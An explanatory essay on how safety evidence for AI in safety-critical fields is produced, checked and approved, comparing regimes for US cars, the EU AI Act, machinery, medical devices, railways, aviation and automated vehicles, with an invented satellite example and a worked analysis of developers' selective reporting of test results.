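# Independent safety assessment and developer-supplied evidence for AI in regulated safety-critical domains

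## What must be shown before an AI system may do safety-critical work?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, railway signals, pacemakers, car brakes and nuclear shutdown systems. Satellites increasingly qualify too, because a collision in orbit can leave debris that threatens other spacecraft for years. In most of these fields, a company can't sell or operate a system until a public regulator formally approves it for a stated use under stated conditions. In some, the law instead accepts the company's own signed declaration, and the regulator intervenes later if the product turns out to be unsafe.

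Before an AI system may do safety-critical work, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from the developer, the organisation that builds the system and wants approval for it. This developer-supplied evidence consists of the tests, analyses and arguments that the developer produces or directs. An independent safety assessment is a judgement on a safety claim by competent people who have no stake in the answer and took no part in the design. Regulators have relied on both for decades, in proportions that vary by industry. Developers now want to use machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, in jobs where mistakes can kill people.

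The level of safety a system must reach is often stated as a number. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, say once in a million demands. The requirement for airliners is much stricter. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected in the working life of all aircraft of that type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no higher than about one in a billion hours.

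### The safety case

Developers in many industries use a safety case to explain why they consider a system safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from its safety standard, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a drone over farmland therefore does not cover the same drone over a city.

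A safety case has three parts: claims about the system, evidence such as measurements and test results, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. An invented case for a delivery drone with a learned autopilot might read, in miniature:

- Claim: the drone will leave its permitted airspace no more than once in a million flights.
- Argument: a separate, conventionally programmed unit tracks the drone's position and takes over near the boundary, so the claim holds even when the learned autopilot makes a mistake.
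- Evidence: an analysis of that unit's design, its test records, and logs from trial flights.

Real safety cases have many layers, with large claims supported by smaller ones. A case can fail even when all its evidence is true. If the drone's autopilot and its backup unit take their position from the same receiver, one faulty receiver makes both fail, and no number of accurate test records for the backup unit will reveal that shared dependence. Someone therefore has to read the argument itself and look for flaws.

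### Producing evidence, checking it and deciding on it

Approving a finished system involves three jobs: producing the evidence, checking whether it supports the claim, and deciding whether the system may go into service. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes similar distinctions. Testing, inspection and audit generate evidence. A review of that evidence leads to a decision on whether the product meets its requirements. A formal statement that it does comes only after that decision, and a test report cannot replace that statement, however good the laboratory.

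*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, found that people discussing AI use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. So when a company announces that outsiders have evaluated its system, the outsiders may have done any of three very different things: run some tests of their own, reviewed the company's tests, or judged the system fit for use.

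In nearly every regime the developer produces most of the evidence, because it has the design records, the test rigs and the engineers who know why the system was designed as it was. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, accepts that a company's self-assessment benefits from this access, and that internal evaluations of AI were then more mature than external ones. It also warns that companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than an outsider would, and concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. There are exceptions to developer-produced evidence, such as US rules on children's products, which require tests by an independent laboratory. But few people propose that regulators or assessors should generate all the evidence for an aircraft or an AI system themselves, and the dispute is mainly about who should check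 the evidence the developer supplies.

Standards bodies classify assessors by their role in a sale. NIST calls the supplier or manufacturer the first party and the purchaser or user the second party. A third party is generally separate from both and, according to an older NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, has no interest in transactions between them. Government has a separate role because it makes and enforces the rules. A third-party assessor of an AI system is therefore an organisation separate from both the developer and the buyer, but it can still depend on the developer for its fees, so it is not necessarily independent.

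Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements before sale or use. The lightest form is self-certification, in which the developer makes a legally binding declaration that its product meets the rules, with no outside check beforehand. Carnahan and Phelps call this a "supplier's declaration of conformity" and say that it generally suits products whose faults have minor consequences, or markets with suitable penalties and a way to remove bad products from sale. Recalling a product cannot undo some kinds of harm, such as a cloud of debris.

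StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* lays out a scheme in which a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify it. The common term "self-certification" is therefore, strictly speaking, a contradiction. In accreditation, a higher body formally confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies themselves vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although many also submit to assessment by their peers.

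### Why learned components are harder to assess

Testing alone cannot show that a system, AI or not, meets the failure rates that aviation demands. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, testing would take more than a century.

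Airliners get approval because engineers also study the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. With that prior confidence, each hour of testing supports a stronger claim about reliability. Under a method called Conservative Bayesian Inference, if engineers are 95% confident that the design has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, which is feasible. A first year of service without failures then helps to justify the next.

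Machine learning removes the step on which this reasoning depends. A neural network stores its behaviour in millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can read those weights the way an engineer reads a design. Developers hope that a network that does well on its training examples will do well on all similar cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this.

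Engineers verify ordinary software against a written specification of what it must do, but developers tend to choose machine learning for tasks where such a specification is hard to write. ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry set common standards for space projects, treats this as one of seven main challenges in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The handbook states that ECSS's existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems, and its own guidance does not cover the highest category of software criticality.

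In 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, then as unknown, and each time the label changed, it failed to establish where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame an especially poor method of combining sensor data. They add that better methods exist, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

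EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. An assessor who inspects only the finished software will therefore miss much of what determines its behaviour. It also helps to ask how the developer chose and labelled the data, and which situations the data leave out.

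Performance can also drift after approval, as traffic, weather, sensors or other users change. Developers update learned systems often, sometimes by retraining them on new data. An update can fix one weakness and create another, so a test result applies only to the version that the developer tested. EASA's draft rules would bar safety-related systems from learning continuously in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation trade press. That would keep each version fixed, but it doesn't settle how much of an assessment to repeat after an update.

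Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, conventional "guards" that check its actions and step in when it breaks a safety rule. The backup unit in the invented drone is one such guard, and ECSS recommends a similar arrangement called a "safety cage". The developer then mainly has to show that the guard works, which engineers know how to do. But a guard needs an accurate picture of the world. A drone's position is easy to check by conventional means, while a car usually relies on machine learning to detect pedestrians, so its guard would too. Other researchers put more weight on careful training and testing of the learned component itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need some of both. Their scepticism about the learned component seems right for the highest-risk uses, since nothing yet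 replaces the understanding of the design that the aviation arithmetic relied on.

### An invented example: 500 satellites

Suppose a company operates 500 satellites in low Earth orbit and asks its regulator to let a learned system choose collision-avoidance manoeuvres without human approval. The company built the system itself, so it is both developer and operator.

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The US military's 18th Space Defense Squadron screens its catalogue of orbiting objects every day and sends out warnings, according to Orbital Radar's *What Is a Satellite Conjunction?*. Each warning gives the time of closest approach, the expected distance and the probability of a collision. The risk can only be given as a probability because nobody knows exactly where either object will be. Closing speeds in low orbit average about 10 kilometres a second,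 according to Orbital Radar's *Conjunction assessment*, so even a centimetre-sized fragment can disable a spacecraft.

An avoidance manoeuvre is a short firing of the satellite's thrusters that shifts its orbit slightly, so that the two objects pass farther apart. It uses fuel, may interrupt service, and puts the satellite on a new path that may bring it close to another object. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, cite an estimate that 99% of conjunction predictions, which warn of close approaches, were false alerts, while operators were spending €14 million a year on avoiding collisions as of 2019.

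The case for automation rests on the number of decisions. SpaceX's roughly 9,400 Starlink satellites made about 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres in 2025, or about 32 each, according to a company filing to the US communications regulator reported in Tesla North's *Space Is Getting Crowded* (2026). At that rate the invented company would face some 16,000 a year, or 44 a day, though the true figure would depend heavily on its orbits and on how cautious it chose to be. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reports that the number of events that trigger avoidance procedures in low orbit rises each year.

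The request would probably count as "advanced automation", the top level on EASA's aviation scale, at which a human has little or no part in the operation as it happens. EASA (2026) published its first proposed guidance for that level only in June. The table lists the fictional company's claims alongside what its regulator cannot learn from the application alone.

| What the invented company claims | What its regulator cannot see |
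|---|---|
| The system responds in time to every warning above an agreed risk level. | Which warnings the company threw out of its training and test data as errors |
| Its manoeuvres lower the risk and create no new conjunctions. | Whether the company's simulator treats position errors realistically, and what the other satellite's operator will do |
| It matched or beat the company's own analysts on 2,000 past conjunctions. | How the company picked those 2,000, and how many earlier versions failed on them |
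| It hands over to a human in unfamiliar conditions. | Whether it recognises them, for instance when a solar storm swells the upper atmosphere and upsets the orbit predictions |
| Updates will not make it worse. | Which version is flying today, and what has changed since the tests |

Even an honest company may leave out relevant evidence, because its engineers may not have asked some of these questions. The regulator can demand some of the missing material. EASA advises authorities to decide early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

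The company reports in its application that none of the 2,000 replayed conjunctions ended in a collision, but this is weaker evidence than it would appear. If each conjunction carried a one-in-10,000 chance of collision with the satellite staying on course, a system that never moved a satellite would have had about an 82% chance of the same record. The collision probability that remains after each manoeuvre is a better measure, but the company calculates it from its own estimates of how uncertain the positions are. The regulator has no independent evidence for those estimates, and if they are too optimistic, a dangerous pass can look safe.

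## Where may a developer certify its own system, and where must an outsider check it?

The law that covers a product determines whether someone outside the company must check it for errors like these. In the United States, a carmaker can put driving software on public roads based on its own certification. An aircraft maker can't deliver a new model until a public authority agrees that the design meets the rules. From 20 January 2027, a European manufacturer that uses machine learning to stop a factory robot from hitting people will probably have to have an outside assessor check that component, though it can declare the rest of the robot safe itself.

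The developer usually runs the tests, so these regimes differ more in who examines the results, who decides, and what happens once the product is in use. Several EU duties for AI have been enacted but don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them in July and moved others into different laws.

### US cars: the maker's own certificate

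The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover brakes, lights, crash protection and other features. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet every applicable standard, attaches a label and starts selling them. It doesn't have to run the tests described in the standards. The law only forbids it to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know the certificate was false. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they are sold. It buys and tests some of them, investigates suspected defects, and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

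Such a certificate covers only what the standards require, and they include no general test of whether software drives safely. A company that adds an automated driving system to an otherwise ordinary car can therefore certify the car without showing NHTSA how well the system drives. It needs an exemption only if it leaves out equipment that a standard requires, such as mirrors. Some states, including California, require their own permits. At the federal level, the main check on the software comes later, through crash reports and NHTSA's authority over defects, which covers unreasonable safety risks whether or not a standard addresses them.

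### Where the EU AI Act relies on the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest requirements only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems count as high-risk because an annex to the Act lists their use, such as sorting job applicants or keeping an electricity supply safe. Others count because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, or are such products themselves.

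The European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 43* assigns seven of the eight groups of listed uses to internal control, a route with no outside assessor. The compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* counts critical infrastructure among those seven.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps for a developer to certify its own system under the EU AI Act. The developer checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, complies with the Act. It then checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system, and plans to monitor it, as the documentation describes. After signing a declaration of conformity, it may put the system into service. National authorities can later ask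 for the documents and order a dangerous system off the market.

In the remaining group, biometric systems such as face recognition, the developer may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications". Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet a legal requirement, and common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can issue. Notified bodies are assessors designated by EU states, and are usually private companies.

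This arrangement is odd in terms of physical safety. A developer of face-recognition software needs an outside assessment if it has no recognised standard to follow, but a developer of software that keeps a gas network within safe pressure can certify its own system whether or not a standard exists. The European Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for the other uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

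A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the developer again carries out itself under internal control. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in service.

No developer has had to follow these rules yet. The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, and if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt too. Whether a system that its developer retrains every few months stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

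### AI inside products that EU law already regulates

For AI inside regulated products, the AI Act relies on existing product law. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products, and become part of the check that the product already undergoes. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in aircraft, cars, trains and now machinery, and the EU plans instead to write corresponding requirements into each sector's law.

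The European Union also used the Omnibus to clarify that a high-risk AI component in a medical device or similar product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law lets the manufacturer follow harmonised standards and assess its own product, it may still do so, provided it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's AI requirements. No manufacturer can meet that condition until those AI standards or specifications exist.

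### Machinery: learned safety components must go to an outsider

The most explicit rule on learned components is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It lets manufacturers of most machines check and declare compliance themselves. Manufacturers of certain more dangerous machines listed in the regulation, including portable chainsaws and many circular saws, may do so only if they have followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

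A notified body must always assess the products on a much shorter list. This list contains vehicle lifts, some cartridge-operated tools, and safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a machine comes with such a system built in, a notified body must still assess that system, but not the rest of the machine.

The manufacturer can choose how an outside organization, called a notified body, carries out the check. The notified body can examine a specimen of the product and its documentation, after which the manufacturer has to keep production in line with the approved design. The notified body can instead examine every unit, or it can approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, which leaves much of the detailed checking of each product to the manufacturer.

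The EU never defined "self-evolving", as Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, so nobody is sure which components the rule covers. The term could mean only systems that keep learning in service. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads it more widely, so that a model trained in advance and then frozen may also count. Intertek would gain business from the wider reading, but the reading makes sense because the EU sends machines to notified bodies when standards are missing or the risks are hard to assess, and both are true of a frozen neural network. On the narrow reading, most learned safety components would fall outside the rule, since few developers would let a safety function change itself on a factory floor.

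In their *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, machine makers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the duty to involve a notified body by at least 24 months. The EU's machinery expert group still recorded this involvement as obligatory in April, in its *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), and the Omnibus changed neither the duty nor its start date.

The Omnibus did change what notified bodies will check. The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add AI-specific requirements to machinery law, but that these need not apply until 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, notified bodies may therefore have to judge learned components against the general machinery requirements. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with safety at work, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that there are no harmonised standards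 on AI under the regulation yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards once the EU has recognised some.

Under the European Union's general requirements, a self-evolving control system must never act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year in case an authority asks for it.

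The Omnibus may also have reduced assessors' access to evidence. Under the earlier arrangement, as Locherer and colleagues described it, the AI Act would have given a notified body assessing a machine's learned safety component the right to see the training data, demand further evidence and, where necessary, examine the model. Those rights no longer apply directly to machinery. The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over covers data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and incident reporting, but not the assessor's access. Notified bodies will have to rely on whatever machinery law lets them demand.

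### Medical devices: a private assessor in Europe, the regulator in America

A European manufacturer can certify the simplest medical devices itself, but most diagnostic AI falls into a higher class. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is class III if a wrong decision could kill someone or do irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must audit the manufacturer's quality system and review its technical files. It reviews the files in full for most class III devices and by sampling for many others.

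In the EU, a medical device manufacturer runs the tests and clinical studies, and picks and pays the notified body. Once the notified body issues a certificate and the manufacturer signs a declaration, the device can go on sale without a public authority's approval. The notified body then audits the manufacturer regularly, and the manufacturer must report serious incidents to national authorities. The EU tightened these rules after a scandal over French breast implants whose maker had held a notified body's certificate.

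From August 2028, the notified bodies that assess medical devices will also check high-risk medical AI against the AI Act. They will have access to training data, which machinery assessors have lost. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the European Union lets these bodies do the work under their existing status if they have already shown certain competences. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

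In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own staff review the data that the manufacturer produces. Reviewers can ask questions and refuse the device, but they seldom test it themselves. Most AI devices reach the market by the "510(k)" route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk takes a route called De Novo. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

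The 510(k) route compares a new product with an older one, so it works best when the two are very similar. An older device may do the same job as a learned system but use a different method and fail in different cases. The FDA can ask for performance data to cover such differences, and often does.

A manufacturer can also submit a plan for updates to the FDA, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

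### Railways: an independent assessor who may work for the company

EU rail law requires an independent assessment, but the assessor need not come from another organisation. Under a 2013 regulation on risk assessment, anyone who wants to make a technical, operational or organisational change to the railway must first decide whether the change is significant for safety. They must consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether they can monitor and reverse it, and the combined effect of other recent changes. A train operator would find it hard to argue that replacing a driver's lookout with learned obstacle detection is not significant.

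For a significant change, the company carries out a formal risk assessment, and an "assessment body" examines both the process and its results. The assessment body must be competent and independent of the design and operation of what is being assessed. It can still be a separate unit of the same company if an accreditation body or other authority has confirmed that it qualifies.

The assessor writes a report but has no veto. The company decides how to act on the conclusions, must justify in writing any part it rejects, and then declares that it has brought all identified risks to an acceptable level. New trains also need authorisation from the EU's rail agency or a national authority, and other bodies check them against technical rules. For changes that need no such authorisation, the company can overrule its assessor, but the written record would look very bad after an accident.

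### Aircraft: the applicant shows, the authority finds

In aviation, the manufacturer must show that a design complies with the law, and the authority makes the formal finding that it does. The manufacturer proposes how it will demonstrate that it meets each requirement, by analysis, ground test or flight test, and then carries out that work. The authority examines the results and decides whether to issue a type certificate, which approves the design. The European authority, EASA, chooses what to examine based on how novel, complex and critical each part of the design is, and how well the manufacturer has performed before. For much of the rest, it relies on approved manufacturers, whose own engineers must check one another's compliance documents. The US authority goes further and lets some manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two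 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Existing rules weren't written with learned software in mind. When a design has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately cover, the authority can write "special conditions" for that one project. This is slow, but it prevents the manufacturer from certifying the design without addressing the gap. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It opened that consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

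These are still proposals, and they don't bring notified bodies into aviation. EU law requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, but it must not interfere with aviation's existing approval methods. The Omnibus extended that duty to seven more articles of aviation law.

### Automated vehicles: one safety case, several kinds of checker

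On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two closely matched texts. One is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, allows countries to approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals.

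Both require the manufacturer to provide a safety case and have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. According to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must keep monitoring and reporting after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft set the standard at a "competent and careful human driver" and made the management system subject to audit.

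Who checks the safety case depends on the country. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security vendor's guide, explains that countries can apply the global regulation through self-certification or national approval. The United States takes part only in the agreement behind that regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country has to put the regulation into effect through its own rulemaking. If the US does so within its present system, a manufacturer could both write and certify its own safety case.

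Under Regulation No. 185, by contrast, a national authority must approve the vehicle, usually with help from a technical service, a test organisation the authority has designated. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation of this kind, so No. 185 can't take effect before the very end of 2026.

The quality of the checker matters more here than it does for brakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Two authorities may well disagree about the same safety case, while two competent laboratories measuring a stopping distance should get nearly the same number. Since a manufacturer can choose where to apply, a lenient authority could give it access to roads in many countries.

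Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the vehicle is expected to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. After authorisation, the government can investigate, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that withholds or falsifies important safety information commits a crime, which is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The full scheme isn't running yet. The government planned to start it in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

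### What decides the route

Of these laws, the Machinery Regulation sets out its reasons most clearly. The Commission has to estimate how serious the danger from a type of machine is, looking at the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people exposed and whether the harm is reversible. A seriously dangerous type must then go to a notified body if one of the following also holds:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.
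- Similar serious accidents keep happening.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and inspections haven't fixed the problem.
- Methods of assessing the risk are uncertain because the machine or technology is new.

Unlike learned safety components, chainsaws don't have to go through a notified body, even though they are dangerous. This is because engineers have known for decades how chainsaws injure people and have written that knowledge into standards.

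Severity of harm alone is a poor guide to whether an outsider must check a system. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, yet new cars go on sale there without prior approval. Regulators treat novelty more consistently. It raises EASA's involvement in an aircraft design, helps to make a change to a railway "significant", and can rule out the FDA's comparison route.

Where standards are lacking, a dangerous machine or a face-recognition system must go to an outside assessor, but the assessment route for AI in a gas network stays the same. An American carmaker in that situation has less to certify, which seems backwards for a new technology.

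The choice between self-certification and outside assessment also depends on assessor capacity, which is unrelated to how dangerous a system is. The Commission must consider this capacity before requiring notified bodies to assess more kinds of AI, and Locherer and colleagues cite warnings that too few of these bodies may be available to assess learned safety components. A government that requires outside checks without enough competent assessors will get long queues or shallow reviews. But a shortage of assessors is not evidence that a system is safe, so if self-certification is allowed because of a shortage, outside checks should be required once the shortage ends.

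The position statement *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) calls for compulsory outside assessment of general-purpose AI and argues that EU law brings in independent third parties "whenever risks are high, complex or uncertain". That is fairly accurate for medical devices and learned machine components, but not for the AI Act's treatment of critical infrastructure.

If damage to spacecraft counted the same as injury to people, the machinery criteria would point to compulsory outside assessment of the invented satellite company's system, because a collision can do irreversible harm and the methods for assessing a learned system's risks are unsettled. If the law treated the system like AI in a gas network, the company could put it into service on its own declaration. Satellites have separate licensing rules, so the choice between outside assessment and self-declaration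 is still largely open.

The table shows the position in late 2026, with dates for duties that don't apply yet.

| Regime | Who tests | Who checks before use | Who decides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US motor vehicles | Manufacturer | Nobody outside the company, at federal level | Manufacturer certifies | NHTSA tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls |
| EU AI Act, listed uses except biometrics (from 2 December 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer declares conformity | National authorities can demand documents and order withdrawal |
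| EU AI Act, biometrics (from 2 December 2027) | Developer | Developer if it fully applies recognised standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | Developer declares conformity, with a notified body's certificate where needed | As for other listed uses |
| EU machinery, self-evolving safety components (from 20 January 2027) | Manufacturer, with examination by the notified body | Notified body | Notified body certifies; manufacturer declares conformity | Manufacturer keeps records; national authorities can order withdrawal |
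| EU medical devices, class IIa and above | Manufacturer | Notified body | Notified body certifies; manufacturer declares conformity | Regular audits and incident reports |
| US medical devices that need FDA review | Manufacturer | FDA staff | FDA | Incident reports, inspections and recalls; planned updates can go ahead under an authorised plan |
| EU railways, significant changes | Company making the change, with its suppliers | Independent assessment body, sometimes in-house | Company declares the risks acceptable; new trains also need public authorisation | Company monitors; national safety authority supervises |
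| EU aircraft | Manufacturer | EASA, mainly on novel, complex or critical parts; the manufacturer's own checkers on much of the rest | EASA | Incident reports and compulsory repairs or changes |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated vehicles (not yet in force) | Manufacturer, plus tests by the authority or its technical service | National authority or its technical service | National authority; other participating countries recognise the approval | Manufacturer monitors and reports |
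| UK Automated Vehicles Act (full scheme planned for late 2027) | Developer or manufacturer | Government | Government authorises the vehicle as self-driving | Investigations, fines, suspension, and prosecution for hiding safety information |

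## How much is safety evidence worth when the developer chose what to report?

In nearly all of these regimes the developer runs the tests, and it usually has some choice about which results to submit. Even if every result is genuine, the regulator can end up far too confident, because a pass that the developer picked from several attempts is weaker evidence than the same pass from a single attempt.

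### One campaign, or the best of five

Suppose a regulator has no idea whether a system is safe, so it starts with a probability of 0.5. The developer runs a test campaign, meaning a planned series of trials with a pass mark. Assume, purely for illustration, that 95% of safe systems pass such a campaign and that 20% of unsafe ones do too. The system passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then works as follows:

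- Probability that a system is safe and passes: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- Probability that a system is unsafe and passes: 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100
- Probability that a system that passed is safe: 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.100) = 0.83

Now suppose the developer runs five campaigns and submits only the best. Suppose also that the campaigns' results are statistically independent for a given system.

- An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so it has at least one pass to submit with probability 1 − 0.328 = 0.672.
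- A safe system fails all five with probability 0.05⁵, about three in ten million, so it practically always has a pass to submit.
- Probability that a system is safe and has a pass to submit: 0.5 × 1 = 0.500
- Probability that a system is unsafe and has a pass to submit: 0.5 × 0.672 = 0.336
- Probability that a system with a submitted pass is safe: 0.500 ÷ (0.500 + 0.336) = 0.60

The regulator may receive the same document whether the developer ran one campaign or chose from several. Among 500 developers with unsafe systems, about 100 could show a genuine pass after one campaign, 336 after five and 446 after ten. When developers can choose from ten campaigns, a submitted pass raises the regulator's probability that a system is safe only from 0.50 to 0.53.

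Real campaigns are rarely this independent of each other. If the developer runs all five in the same flawed simulator, they will tend to pass or fail together, so the developer gains little by choosing the best one. If all five always agree, a submitted pass is worth 0.83 again. With five campaigns, a pass is therefore worth between 0.60 and 0.83, and the regulator usually can't tell where in that range it falls.

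### What an outside reviewer can add

An outside reviewer who reads only the developer's dossier of evidence can't undo this selection. The reviewer can confirm that the campaign followed its procedure and that the figures add up, but the best of five campaigns will also pass both checks. A careful review may still be useful for finding flaws in the safety argument. But it makes matters worse if the regulator takes the reviewer's signature as confirmation of the 0.83.

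A reviewer who sees all five results can judge the system's safety much better. The table applies Bayes' rule to each possible record. A developer with any of these records could submit a dossier containing one genuine pass.

| Passes in five campaigns | Chance of this record if the system is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.03% | 99.96% |
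| 4 | 20% | 0.6% | 97% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 41% | 0.007% |

A reviewer who can't see the old results can run a new test campaign. Starting from 0.60, a pass raises the probability to 0.88 and a failure lowers it to 0.09. A pass in the new campaign alone would have given a probability of 0.83, so the developer's hand-picked pass adds very little.

This works only if the new campaign avoids the old one's mistakes. If the reviewer uses the developer's simulator, the simulator's errors will affect the new results too. The reviewer must also report the result whatever it is. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that outsiders don't always do this when the company under review pays them.

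### Selective reporting in medicine and AI

Medicine has an unusually clear record of selective reporting because the FDA, which approves both drugs and medical devices, sees trials that doctors don't. Drug companies must submit information on all their trials when they apply for approval, according to *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, an analysis of FDA files. A team led by Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* reports that companies had registered 74 trials with the FDA, but only 51 had published results. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that the FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those.

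The journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36. A doctor who carefully read every published paper would still have had a much more favorable view of the drugs than an FDA reviewer with the complete list. When researchers requested the FDA's files on six of the drugs, the agency released documents that left out the average improvement for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit.

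In AI, the best-documented case of selective reporting concerns rankings of ability, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had quietly let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Because Meta was choosing among different models, its best score may partly reflect a better model, but the paper's experiments and simulations showed that this kind of choice also inflates scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

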